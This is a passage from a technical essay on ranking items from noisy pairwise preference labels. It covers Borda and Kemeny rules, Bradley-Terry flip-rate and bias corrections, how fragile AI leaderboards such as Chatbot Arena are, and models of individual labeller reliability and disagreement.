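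Recovering the exact order by counting wins takes many labels in this model. Neighbours have the same win probability against every third item, so their Borda scores differ only because of their own comparison. The difference is 2g/(n − 1), or about 0.03 for g = 0.3 and n = 20, and chance variation in the other comparisons easily hides it. Counting would need about 48 labels per pair, or roughly 9,100 in total, to put two given neighbours in the right order 95% of the time. A majority vote of five labels on those two neighbours would be right 94% of the time. In a balanced design, a Bradley-Terry fit has the same weakness as counting because it also ranks items by their wins.

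This is consistent with Shah and Wainwright's proof that counting is close to the best possible method. Their worst case covers all win probabilities with a given gap in Borda score, while noisy sorting assumes much more about how the labels arise.

Mao and colleagues propose a method that repeatedly refines win counts. If two items have very different counts, it treats their order as settled and replaces their labels with the expected win rate, which removes some noise. It then recounts using new labels for the uncertain pairs. The method comes close to the best possible rate, but the proof requires every pair to have the same error rate.

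### When labels are close to coin tosses

The most likely order need not begin with the item most likely to be best. An item's probability of being best is the sum of the probabilities of all the orders that put it first. Young found that when labels are only slightly better than chance, the Borda winner is the item most likely to be best, although Kemeny's rule still gives the most likely full order.

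This is because, at very high noise, an order's probability falls almost linearly with the number of labels it contradicts. Across all the orders that put A first, every pair that doesn't include A appears equally often each way round. If all pairs have the same number of labels, those pairs contribute the same amount whichever item is first, so only A's own wins and losses affect its probability of being first.

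In the Schrödinger's cat example, which response is most likely to be the best depends on how accurate the labels are. If labels are right 75% of the time, B is about eight times as likely as A to be the best response. If they are right only 52% of the time, A is about 8% more likely than B to be the best. The 75% figure is much more plausible here, because nearly random labels would rarely fit one order as well as these do.

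Procaccia, Reddi and Shah, in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives*, extend Young's result to choosing several items. When labels are noisy enough, the k items with the most wins are the set most likely to contain the best item and most likely to be the true top k. The proof covers only labels that are barely more accurate than coin tosses, but simulations suggest the result is useful more widely. With ten items, ten labels per pair and 55% accuracy, counting wins found the best item more often than Kemeny's rule did, and nearly as often as the best possible method.

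### How well the model fits people

Asking one person twice is closer to the fixed-answer version, because the same knowledge and tastes affect both answers. But people also make fresh errors and change their minds, as the small retest described earlier suggests. Asking many people is closer to the version with fresh errors, as long as they don't share the same misconceptions.

In *The Importance of Being Expert* (2015), Anagnostopoulos, Becchetti and colleagues tested whether adding workers always makes the majority more accurate. They asked workers on the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower which of two pictures had fewer dots and which of two cars cost more, and collected at least 21 answers per pair. As they added workers, the majority's accuracy approached 100% on the dots but levelled off at 60% to 70% on the 47 pairs of cars with prices within 20% of each other.

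If each worker had independently been right 65% of the time on every pair, the majority of 21 would have been right about 92% of the time. Instead, the crowd probably leaned towards the wrong car on roughly a third of the pairs, and asking more people like them would have given the same wrong answer.

Even the fixed-answer guarantees may not apply to such mistakes, because they require errors on different pairs to be largely unrelated. Braverman and Mossel allow some dependence, provided that each label is still right with probability at least 1/2 + g whatever the other labels are. A shared misconception about a brand breaks this condition. If everyone overestimates the price of one car, labellers will pick it over many cars that cost more, and Kemeny's rule will rank it far too high while contradicting few labels.

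The assumption of equal error rates is also unrealistic, because people make more mistakes on close pairs. In the dot task, the majority was least accurate when the numbers of dots were within 10% of each other. An upset between distant items should therefore be stronger evidence against an order than an upset between neighbours, but Kemeny's rule counts them equally. *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities* gives a majority more weight the further apart an order places the two items.

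The looser version of noisy sorting allows distant pairs to be easier, but g must then describe the hardest pair. If labellers are equally likely to pick either response in that pair, g is zero and the guarantees no longer hold. Such pairs may be common in AI preference data, judging by the near-ties in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Two equally good responses have no meaningful "right" order, so a method that fails only on those pairs may still be good enough.

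Anagnostopoulos and colleagues propose a threshold model that fits their results better. If two items differ by more than a threshold, workers err at a low, steady rate. If the difference is smaller, their answers can be arbitrary, or even wrong every time. Experts have a lower threshold, so the researchers suggest using ordinary workers to find a shortlist and experts to choose from it.

Some practical tools use the name "noisy sorting" for a different model. *Fullrank* (Niederman, 2025) ranks a list from its user's pairwise comparisons. It fits a Thurstone model, in which distant items are easier to compare, and estimates how uncertain the ranking is. An earlier tool, Resorter, fits a Bradley-Terry model. The guarantees for noisy sorting with a constant error rate therefore don't carry over directly to either program. Niederman's examples of noise also come from different sources: a chess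 player who wins 60% of decisive games against a rival, an AI response that three-quarters of raters prefer, and a food that one person prefers on 80% of days. The same model can fit all three, but only the last is about one person's inconsistency.

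## Which labelling mistakes change the order, and which only shrink the scores?

Mistakes that affect every label with the same probability shrink the fitted scores. They leave the order intact in a balanced design but can reverse two items in an unbalanced one. Mistakes that consistently favour one kind of item, such as the longer response, can change the order in any design.

### Random flips in a balanced design

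Suppose a labeller would choose i over j with probability P, but records the opposite choice with probability e, whatever the pair. The recorded label then favours i with probability

P(1 − e) + (1 − P)e = e + (1 − 2e)P

If every label has the same probability e of being flipped, and e is below one half, a win rate above 50% stays above 50%. With enough labels on every pair, the Copeland order doesn't change. A Borda score is an average of win rates, so a score of B becomes e + (1 − 2e)B, which keeps the Borda order the same. In a balanced design, the Bradley-Terry order matches the Borda order, so it doesn't change either.

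The flips still shrink the gap between two Borda scores to 1 − 2e times its true size, where e is the flip rate. The number of labels needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of the gap, so a flip rate of 5% requires about 23% more labels, and a rate of 20% requires about 2.8 times as many.

Shrinkage is harmless if only the order matters. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) makes this argument about reward models, which can pick out the best response as long as their scores preserve the true order. Flips preserve the order of the win rates on individual pairs. But a Bradley-Terry fit adds gaps together to place items that nobody compared directly, and flips shrink large gaps by a bigger proportion than small ones, so the fitted order can still change.

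### How flips reverse the order in an unbalanced design

Suppose four items follow Bradley-Terry exactly, with true scores of 4.0 for A, 3.6 for B, 1.8 for D and 0 for C. A would beat B in 60% of comparisons, but people compare only A with C, B with D, and D with C. The table shows what happens with unlimited labels if 5% of them flip.

| Pair | True gap | True win rate | Win rate after flips | Fitted gap |
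|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–C | 4.0 | 98.2% | 93.4% | 2.65 |
| B–D | 1.8 | 85.8% | 82.2% | 1.53 |
| D–C | 1.8 | 85.8% | 82.2% | 1.53 |

The three pairs form a chain, so the fit can match every win rate exactly. If C's score is 0, A's is 2.65 and B's is 1.53 + 1.53 = 3.06. B now ranks first, and the model predicts that it beats A 60% of the time, when in fact A beats B 60% of the time. The flips shrank the one large gap behind A's score by a third, but shrank the two moderate gaps behind B's score by only 15% each. With 5% flips no win rate can exceed 95%, so no single fitted gap can exceed 2.94, however large the true gap is.

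In this example, the order reverses once the flip rate passes about 1.3%. More labels on the same three pairs would not fix this. Adding direct comparisons of A with B, as many as for each of the other pairs, would restore the right order, with fitted scores of about 3.1 for A and 2.8 for B.

Real leaderboards are unbalanced too. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites a case study of Chatbot Arena in which replacing 10% of votes with coin tosses moved two AI models by up to five places. Half of the coin tosses match the original vote, so this amounts to a 5% flip rate.

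### Estimating the flip rate

A model can allow for flips by including their rate:

P(i beats j) = e + (1 − 2e)σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

where σ is the logistic curve. If the researcher knows that e is 0.05, the observed 93.4% for A over C corresponds to a true rate of (0.934 − 0.05) / 0.9 = 98.2%. The fit then recovers all four scores and puts A first.

Psychologists use the same idea to allow for lapses of attention in perception experiments. In *The psychometric function I*, Wichmann and Hill (2000) describe an observer who judges which of two displays contains a faint pattern. The observer makes no mistakes at the easiest level until the last of its 50 trials, when they blink and guess wrongly. That one answer cuts the slope of the fitted curve from 1.045 to 0.560, because an error on such an easy trial is nearly impossible under a model without lapses. When Wichmann and Hill also estimated a lapse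 rate, limited to between 0 and 6%, the slope was 1.062.

AI researchers have also used this correction. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early project that trained AI systems on people's comparisons of short video clips, assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which flips 5% of the labels. It made this assumption because people still make some errors even when the difference between two clips is extreme. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) instead estimated the rate from the labels.

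Some sets of labels contain no information about the flip rate. In the four-item example, any rate from zero up to about 6.6% fits the three win rates perfectly. B ranks first if the assumed rate is below about 3.8%, and A ranks first if it is higher. Comparing A with B directly also solves this problem. The fitted gaps from A to B, B to D and D to C add up to 3.42, but the direct gap from A to C is only 2.65. If the items follow Bradley-Terry apart from the flips, only a flip rate of 5% makes the sum equal the direct gap.

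Measuring the flip rate generally requires labels on pairs that a careful person would almost never get wrong. *Oh, that pesky lapse rate*, a guide from the Palamedes Toolbox, software for perception experiments, simulates 3,000 answers at five levels of difficulty. The simulated observer never lapses but is right only about 87% of the time even at the easiest level. The fit's most likely lapse rate is 6.6%, though curves with rates of 0% and 10% fit about equally well. The guide recommends adding some very easy trials, where almost any error must be a lapse. About 460 labels on obvious pairs would measure a 5% flip rate to within two percentage points. Choosing only close pairs saves labels but gives very little information about the flip rate.

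The lapse rate also depends on who is answering. *Psychophysical measurements in children* (Witton, Talcott and Henning, 2017) reports that lapse rates in trained adults rarely approach 5%, but that 350 schoolchildren got 19% of easy trials wrong in a test of pitch. A single rate for everyone is therefore a simplification, and models of individual labellers let the rate vary from person to person.

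Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, fitted a flip-rate model to 15 datasets, including chess games, friendships between pupils and fights between animals. The model predicted held-out results at least as well as every alternative they tried, within the margin of error. The animal data often gave strong evidence of flips. The sports data gave little, perhaps partly because most sporting contests are fairly even, which makes a high flip rate hard to distinguish from a small difference in skill. None of the datasets contained people's judgements of texts.

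The same model connects Bradley-Terry to noisy sorting. If all the score gaps are very large, a label is wrong only when it has been flipped, so every label is wrong with the same probability e. Kemeny's rule then gives the best-fitting order.

### A preference for the first position

Unlike random flips, position bias pushes labels in a consistent direction. In a simple model, the response shown first gains a constant b, so i beats j with probability σ(sᵢ − sⱼ + b) when i comes first and σ(sᵢ − sⱼ − b) when it comes second. With b = 1, the first of two equally good responses wins 73% of the time. A response that appears first more often than its rivals will therefore rank too high.

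Showing each pair equally often in both orders removes this advantage, but it doesn't restore the true gaps. With b = 1, a true gap of 1 gives win rates of 88% and 50% in the two orders. The average of 69% corresponds to a gap of only 0.80. A true gap of 4 shrinks to 3.58, so small gaps shrink by a larger proportion than large ones, whereas flips shrink large gaps more. *OSCAR* (2026) derives this shrinkage for AI judges and shows that including b in the model removes it. The shrinkage doesn't change the order in a balanced design, but it could reverse close items in an unbalanced one, as flips can. Fitting b requires a record of which response came first. Some software, such as Toloka's *NoisyBradleyTerry*, estimates a separate bias towards the left-hand item for each labeller.

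The human labels described earlier showed a small effect of position or none, but AI judges often show a large one. In *PRIMEAPE*, AI judges saw each pair in both orders. They chose the response shown first both times on 15.0% of comparisons, and the response shown second both times on 4.2%. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) finds that position decided 40% of the items in the median of 27 sets of AI judgements. Projects that mix human and AI labels therefore have more reason to fit the constant.

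### A preference for longer answers

Swapping the positions of two responses doesn't remove the effect of length, because each response has the same length in either position. If labellers add γ to a response's score for every extra 100 words, they judge a response with true score s and length L (in hundreds of words) as if its score were s + γL. Collecting more labels gives a more precise estimate of this combined score, even if the researcher wants s alone.

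For a fixed set of essays, no statistical model can separate the two, because each essay has only one length. Separation is possible when the items are AI models, since each model writes many responses of different lengths. The fit can then compare how a model does when its response is longer than its opponent's with how it does when its response is shorter. The usual method adds the length difference to the Bradley-Terry formula as a covariate:

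P(i beats j) = σ(sᵢ − sⱼ + γ(Lᵢ − Lⱼ))

The scores s then predict which response would win if both were equally long. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the Chatbot Arena leaderboard has made this kind of adjustment by default since May 2025, for length, headers, list items and bold text. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) applies the same method to French votes. *Copilot Arena* (2025), which ranks AI models by programmers' choices between code suggestions, adjusted for response length and speed and found that its broad tiers of models barely changed.

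Adjusting for length can remove real merit as well as bias. Suppose model X writes 200 more words than model Y on average, because it adds worked examples that readers find useful, and X wins 65% of their comparisons, a score gap of 0.62. If the fitted γ is 0.3 per 100 extra words, length accounts for 0.6 of the gap and the two models rank almost equal. That would be right only if readers preferred X's responses just for being longer. The votes would be the same in that case, so a positive γ shows that longer responses win more often but not why.

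To find out why, researchers have to change length while keeping the content fixed, or ask labellers to check specific qualities. Both are hard, the first because cutting a text usually removes content. A more modest precaution is to publish the ranking with and without the adjustment for length, as *RSI Arena* does. If two models swap places, readers can see that their order depends on how much credit length deserves.

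### Errors on close and distant pairs

Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that the same number of labelling mistakes does more damage on pairs with very different scores than on pairs with close scores. Under Bradley-Terry, reversing a label on a pair with a score gap of g changes the log-probability of the labels by g. A reversed label therefore barely changes that probability when the two items are nearly equal, but it is strong evidence of a mistake when they are very unequal.

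This calculation measures how surprising a mistake is, not how much it affects the ranking. In a balanced design, every reversed label moves one win from one item to the other, however far apart the items are. Brocai and Becker's other argument explains the effect on the ranking better. Reversals on close pairs go in both directions and tend to cancel out, while reversals on distant pairs nearly always take a win from the better item. A 5% flip rate lowers the better item's win rate by one percentage point if it was 60%, but by nearly five points if it was 98%.

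Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all matched human labels exactly 60% of the time and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. The judges' rankings were much less accurate when more of the errors were on pairs of items that were far apart. Some of these judges were very unusual, since they were better at close calls than at obvious ones.

The researchers then tested six AI judges on 200 school texts and 200 student essays with human ratings, asking about each pair in both orders. Across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, a judge's consistency on distant pairs had a rank correlation of 0.897 with the accuracy of its ranking, compared with 0.245 for close pairs. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, gave the same verdict in both orders on 22% of the school-text pairs, while GPT-5.4-nano did so on 78%. Yet their rankings were almost equally accurate, with correlations of 0.676 and 0.691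 to the human ranking. These results concern AI judges, so they are only indirect evidence about human labellers.

Human labellers sometimes disagree on pairs that aren't close. Jha divided the MultiPref comparisons into thirds by the quality gap between the two AI models, and found that the expert and crowd labels differed on 48.1% of the closest third and 51.4% of the widest. However, a weaker model sometimes writes the better response, so a wide gap between models doesn't guarantee a wide gap between two particular responses.

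Close pairs also matter more when the aim is to rank neighbours at the top of a list. A labeller who can only tell excellent models from poor ones is little help in deciding which of two excellent models is better.

### How few votes can decide first place

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top of a leaderboard. Trying every set would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributes to the score gap between two models. They removed the votes that most supported the current order, then refitted Bradley-Terry to check that the order had changed. The method can miss a smaller set, so its results are upper limits on the number of votes needed.

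| Data | Total votes or games | Number removed to change first place |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | 10,501 | 18 |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 24,469 | 61 |
| MT-Bench, human labels | 3,355 | 92 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 |

In both Chatbot Arena votes, one of the two leading versions of GPT-4 lost to a far weaker model. Removing a vote from a Bradley-Terry fit moves the scores roughly in proportion to the difference between the result and the predicted probability, so a loss that was assigned a 2% chance has about 49 times the influence of the expected win. When the researchers showed the responses to GPT-5.1, it predicted that typical users would prefer the leading model's response both times. That suggests error or unusual taste, but it doesn't show which.

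The leaderboard is less fragile than the figure of two votes out of 57,477 implies. The data cover 64 models, so most votes don't involve either leader, and the leaders were nearly tied. With the second-placed model excluded, changing first place took 38 removals, and with the second to fifth excluded it took 63. Removing votes at random also did much less harm. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of Chatbot Arena votes, about 575 of them, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. On every other dataset, the top model stayed first in all 100.

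Margins of error based on random resampling don't fully protect a ranking from changing when a few votes are removed. Chatbot Arena also reports a ranking in which models share a place if their margins overlap, and removing 29 votes changed which models shared first place. MT-Bench was the most robust set, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its expert labellers and carefully chosen questions. It also has only six models, so its leaders may be further apart in score.

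Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the test to reversed and added votes. On the same Chatbot Arena data, they changed first place with three reversals, five removals or nine additions. Reversing a vote usually has more effect than removing or adding one because it removes one result and adds its opposite. When the new order had to hold beyond the margins of error, they needed 13 times as many changes on average. On WebDev Arena they needed 179 removals where Huang and colleagues needed 18, so failing to find a small set of votes that changes the order is weak evidence that none exists.

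Random clicking is unlikely to land on the votes that would change the ranking, but someone who wants to promote a model can choose them. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top of the Chatbot Arena ranking.

### Limiting the influence of single labels

A flip-rate model also limits how much one upset, a label that favours the lower-scored item, can change the scores. The table shows how strongly a single upset pulls the two items' scores together, on a scale where 1 is the strongest pull any label can have under Bradley-Terry.

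| Score gap | Bradley-Terry | With a 5% flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

Under Bradley-Terry, the most surprising labels have the most influence on the scores. With a flip rate added, very surprising labels count as probable mistakes and have almost no influence. This protects the ranking from careless clicks, but it also tends to discount real upsets, such as a weak model's wins over a strong one on a certain kind of question.

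Another approach looks for corrupted results in the whole table of comparisons. Under Bradley-Terry, log-odds are score differences, so the cells of the table must fit a simple pattern. *CURATRON* (2024) uses this pattern to recover an approximately correct order even when an adversary has altered some comparisons. Its guarantee requires a number of labels per pair that grows roughly with the square of the number of items, so it offers little assurance for a large leaderboard with few votes on most pairs.

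Adding a small, equal number of imaginary wins to both sides of every pair keeps the scores finite. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) shows that in a balanced design the order still follows the win counts, however many wins are added, so if mistakes have already put the win counts in the wrong order, this adjustment won't correct it.

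## Can a model tell a careless labeller from one who disagrees?

With enough labels from one person, a model can usually detect whether that person answers at random. But labels alone can't show whether someone who consistently contradicts the majority is mistaken or wants something different. The usual models of individual labellers count that person's disagreements as errors, because they assume there is only one true ranking.

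### One parameter per labeller

The flip-rate model in the previous section used the same rate for everyone. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, gave each labeller a separate rate. In their model, Crowd-BT, labeller k reports the Bradley-Terry outcome with probability qₖ and reverses it otherwise:

P(k prefers i to j) = qₖ σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) + (1 − qₖ) σ(sⱼ − sᵢ)

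If q is 1, the model is ordinary Bradley-Terry. If q is 0.5, the formula gives 50% for every pair, so the person's labels have no effect on the scores. If q is near 0, the person usually picks the worse item, perhaps because they misread the instructions, and the fit counts each of their labels in reverse.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, instead multiply the score gap by a precision γₖ for each labeller:

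P(k prefers i to j) = F(γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ))

A labeller with zero precision chooses at random, and one with negative precision tends to choose the lower-scored item. F can be the logistic or the normal curve. The q model and the precision model describe different kinds of unreliability. The table compares a labeller with q = 0.8 to one whose precision gives the same result at a score gap of 1, using the logistic curve for both.

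| Score gap | Ordinary Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, q = 0.8 | Precision of 0.57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 64% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 76% |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 91% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 80% | 97% |

Crowd-BT suits labellers who sometimes click without reading, since they get even obvious pairs wrong, while the precision model suits those who read carefully but miss small differences.

### Estimating scores and labellers together

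Both noise models alternate between estimating the true order and estimating each labeller's reliability, because each estimate depends on the other. Suppose three people compare responses from three AI models, A, B and C, on many prompts. Rosa is reliable, Tom answers at random, and Vera picks the worse response because she misread the instructions.

| Labeller | A against B | B against C | A against C |
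|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 30–10 | 30–10 | 36–4 |
| Tom | 20–20 | 20–20 | 20–20 |
| Vera | 5–15 | 5–15 | 2–18 |
| Total | 55–45 | 55–45 | 58–42 |

Crowd-BT then works as follows, leaving out the small penalty that keeps its scores finite.

1. Set every q to 1 and fit ordinary Bradley-Terry to the totals. Neighbouring models come out 0.17 points apart, so A should beat B 54% of the time and C 59% of the time.
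2. Hold the scores fixed and find the q that makes each person's labels most probable. Rosa favours the better model even more often than the scores predict, so her q stays at its maximum of 1. Tom's falls to 0.5 and Vera's to 0.
3. Hold these values fixed and refit the scores. Tom's labels no longer count and Vera's count in reverse, so the totals become 45–15, 45–15 and 54–6. The gap between neighbours rises to 1.10, which gives win rates of 75% and 90%.
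4. Estimate q again. Nothing changes, so the procedure stops.

Real data usually take more rounds. But even in this simple example, the labels don't establish that Rosa is the reliable one. The order C, B, A fits them equally well if Vera has a q of 1 and Rosa a q of 0. The procedure rated Rosa as reliable because she gave twice as many labels as Vera. If Vera had given twice as many, it would have put C first. If they had given equal numbers, every total would have split evenly, and step 1 would have produced no gap to start from.

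*am-ELO*, which applies the logistic precision model to AI leaderboards, shows the same problem in real data. Without a constraint on the precisions, two of five runs from random starting points produced one ranking and the other three produced its exact reverse. The paper fixes the direction by requiring the precisions to add up to 1, assuming that most labellers are responsible.

### How much do rankings improve?

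Chen and colleagues simulated 100 items and 100 labellers of varying quality, with ten labels on each of 400 pairs. The table shows the share of all pairs that each method ordered correctly. In the last column, each q started at the labeller's accuracy on five test pairs with known answers.

| Average q | Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, starting at q = 1 | Crowd-BT, starting from test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
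| 0.91 | 88.2% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| 0.67 | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| 0.50 | 54.2% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| 0.33 | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |
| 0.17 | 14.4% | 12.2% | 87.8% |

When most labellers give reversed answers, Crowd-BT without test pairs ranks the items in reverse, and five test pairs per person are enough to correct this. The result in the middle row is probably partly luck. Good and bad labellers were evenly balanced, but the ordinary fit was slightly closer to the correct order than to its reverse, and Crowd-BT amplified that difference.

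The gains on real labels were smaller. In the same study, 624 people made 12,728 comparisons of the reading difficulty of 491 documents with known grade levels. Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of pairs correctly, against 68.2% for ordinary Bradley-Terry. Most of these labellers were good, and Crowd-BT classed about half of them as perfect. Jin and colleagues report that their precision model outperformed earlier methods on comparisons of text difficulty and countries' populations.

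Accounting for labeller quality helps most when quality is uneven. In *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025) assume that each person makes an informed judgement with some probability and otherwise chooses at random. Their method, BBQ, also uses priors to keep estimates moderate when there are few labels. They collected comparisons of compressed images from screened and unscreened labellers, then resampled the data many times. The table shows how often the top-ranked item in a resample was also top-ranked in the full data.

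| Labellers | Bayesian Bradley-Terry without labeller quality | Crowd-BT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened | 98.9% | 98.6% | 99.8% |
| Unscreened | 24.3% | 33.2% | 61.9% |
| Both groups | 75.1% | 85.3% | 99.3% |

These figures measure stability, and a method can be stable but wrong. The only check against a known answer was the original image, which was included in the set and should rank first. On the unscreened data, only BBQ ranked it first. The correlations for the full ranking differed by less than 0.01 between the methods in each row, so the benefit was mainly at the top of the ranking.

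For AI leaderboards, the main obstacle is that most voters cast few votes. Short records are unreliable, since someone tossing a coin will match the majority on at least 14 of 20 labels about 6% of the time. *am-ELO* started with 33,000 Chatbot Arena votes from 13,000 internet addresses, but only 42 labellers had cast at least 50 votes, and keeping only theirs left 4,321, about 13% of the data. On those votes, the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen win a higher probability than a randomly chosen loss rose from 75.0% to 75.8%.

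*am-ELO* also altered some people's votes to test whether its method could identify bad labellers. The method scored 90% to 95% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. But the test's "random" labellers had half of their decisive votes changed to ties and the other half switched to the other model. Their votes were therefore partly reversed, which makes these labellers easier to spot than people who really vote at random.

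### Reliability weights in AI training

Huang, Zong and colleagues estimate labeller reliability without scoring the items. For each possible true preference ("first", "second" or "tie"), their method estimates how often each labeller gives each of those answers. It alternates between estimating these rates and estimating the true preferences. It then drops pairs whose most likely true answer is a tie, and gives the remaining pairs more weight in training when reliable labellers agree on them. In the version with the best length-adjusted result, an evenly split pair gets a weight of 0.50 and a unanimous pair gets 0.88.

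The researchers used the weighted pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains an AI system on preferences without a separate reward model. With labels from MultiPref, the length-adjusted win rate of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters against a version of GPT-4 rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. On a harder benchmark, the Llama model's score rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, but a Qwen model's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

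It is unclear how much of the gain comes from identifying unreliable people. The method classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under equal weighting, so it also removed many disputed pairs. With HelpSteer2, it improved the Llama model's length-adjusted win rate by a similar amount, from 28.8% to 31.8%. That dataset doesn't identify its labellers, so the researchers treated the first label in every pair's list as coming from one person, the second as coming from another, and so on. They found systematic differences between these positions, but each position may still mix several people's labels.

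### What happens to a consistent minority

Suppose 70 of 100 labellers prefer thorough responses and 30 prefer brief ones, and the two criteria produce opposite orders. Everyone labels many pairs and follows their own criterion carefully. Crowd-BT estimates a q near 1 for the 70 and near 0 for the 30, so it counts the minority's labels in reverse, as support for the order the minority rejects. A response that 70% of people prefer then gets a fitted win rate near 100%.

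BBQ cannot reverse anyone's labels, because its lowest quality score describes a coin-tosser. It gives these 30 people almost no influence instead. Its calculation also discounts milder dissent. If a labeller's quality is 0.6 and the current scores give an item a 90% chance of winning, a label for that item has a 73% chance of being informed:

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.73

A label for the other item has a 23% chance, so it counts about a third as much. Aczel and colleagues found that some unscreened labellers disagreed with the final ranking more than half the time. They treat this disagreement as noise, which is plausible for image quality but would be harder to defend for political or moral questions.

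*am-ELO* suggests warning or excluding labellers with low precision and paying the rest in proportion to their precision. Since precision measures agreement with the overall ranking, labellers could then earn more by guessing what the majority will say.

Letting a labeller's reliability vary from pair to pair only partly separates carelessness from disagreement. Gupta and Narayanan (2018) proposed such a model in *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators*, where a labeller's chance of flipping the true preference depends on the pair. The model can represent someone who is reliable on cooking and unreliable on physics, but it still treats every departure from the estimated order as a flip. Huang and colleagues describe the "true preference" they use as a statistical summary of diverse labels, not an objectively correct answer, but they still score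 labellers against it.

### Allowing for more than one order

Test questions with known answers can provide evidence that the other labels lack. If Vera also picks the wrong response when one of the two contains an obvious arithmetic mistake, she has probably misread the instructions. If she gets those pairs right, she is more likely to really disagree with the other labellers elsewhere. The test isn't conclusive, because someone who is careful about facts can still be careless about matters of taste. Chen and colleagues suggest that, without an expert to supply the answers, a pair can serve as a test if more than ten people labelled it and at least 90% of them agreed. On a question of values, such a test would again penalise people for being in a minority.

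Another approach assumes several groups of labellers, each with its own scores. Fitting this mixture also alternates between two steps. One uses all of a person's labels to estimate the probability that they belong to each group, and the other refits each group's scores using those probabilities as weights. Suppose two equally large groups have opposite tastes, and people follow their group's taste on 80% of pairs. Someone who sides with the first group on four labels out of five is 4³ = 64 times as likely to belong to it as to the second. If each person gave only one label, every pair would split evenly and the labels would contain no evidence of the groups. Jin and colleagues make a related criticism of mixtures that ignore who gave each label.

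A mixture would put Rosa and Vera in separate groups and fit their labels exactly as well as Crowd-BT does, because a person who reverses one set of scores has the same probability of giving any label as a person who sincerely holds the opposite scores. The two models differ only in whether they classify Vera as reversing the scores or disagreeing with them. A mixture also needs to allow for carelessness, since Tom fits neither group.

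A hierarchical model lets people differ by degrees around a common average. Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, used one for ambiguous questions in psychiatry, such as whether to admit a patient involuntarily. Eight clinicians rated how valid each of five answers was, and the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons. Their model multiplies the score gap by a slope for each clinician and adds a personal offset. The researchers assume that most of the variation is legitimate, because some experts are stricter than others. The slope has the same mathematical role as the precision in the model from Jin and colleagues, who interpret it as accuracy. The clinicians still share one set of scores, so they can differ in how sharply they separate the answers, but they can order them differently only if a slope is negative.

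A fuller version gives each person their own scores, spread around the average. It treats a person's dissent as probable noise when they have given few labels, and as a real difference once they have given enough. Suppose the average gap between two responses is 2 points, personal gaps vary around it with a variance of 1, and the estimate from one person's labels is −1. If that estimate has a variance of 4, the model gives it a weight of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 and puts the person's gap at 1.4. With ten times as many labels, the variance falls to 0.4, the weight rises to 0.71 and the model puts the gap at −0.14.

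### What a second answer reveals

Suppose half of all labels favour A over B. Every labeller might be choosing at random, or half might firmly prefer A and the other half firmly prefer B. If each labeller gives only one label, we can't tell these cases apart, however many labels we collect. But if the same labellers answer again, those choosing at random will repeat their choice half the time, while those with firm preferences will always repeat it.

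The same idea works between these extremes. Let p be a person's own chance of choosing A, and suppose their two answers are independent once p is fixed. Two answers from one person then match more often than answers from two different people, and the difference is

self-agreement − agreement between people = 2 × variance of p

If people repeat their own choices 80% of the time and agree with each other 62% of the time, p has a variance of 0.09, or a standard deviation of 0.3. Memory can inflate this variance, because someone who remembers a random choice may repeat it. A high variance also doesn't show that people differ in taste, since someone with a firm misconception can make the same mistake each time.

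A second answer also helps when people differ in how strongly they feel. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal people's average score for a response. Suppose 32.4% of people favour A by 4 points, the rest favour B by 1 point, and everyone chooses according to Bradley-Terry. A wins 50% of the labels, just as it would if everyone were indifferent, yet people favour it by 0.62 points on average.

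In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026), Halpern and colleagues show how much two comparisons per person can reveal under stronger assumptions. Each person has hidden weights on known features of the responses, such as length or formality, and everyone's weights have the same overall size. One comparison per person identifies the average weights, which is enough to find the response with the highest average score. Two identify the whole distribution of weights. People in this model never contradict themselves, so the second comparison has to be of a different pair. It shows which preferences go together, for instance whether the people who like short answers also like informal ones. Real labellers do contradict themselves, and the paper also describes a result by Chidambaram and colleagues that allows for this by assuming people choose according to Bradley-Terry. There too, one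 comparison per person cannot separate indifference from an even split, while two can identify the types of people under mild conditions.

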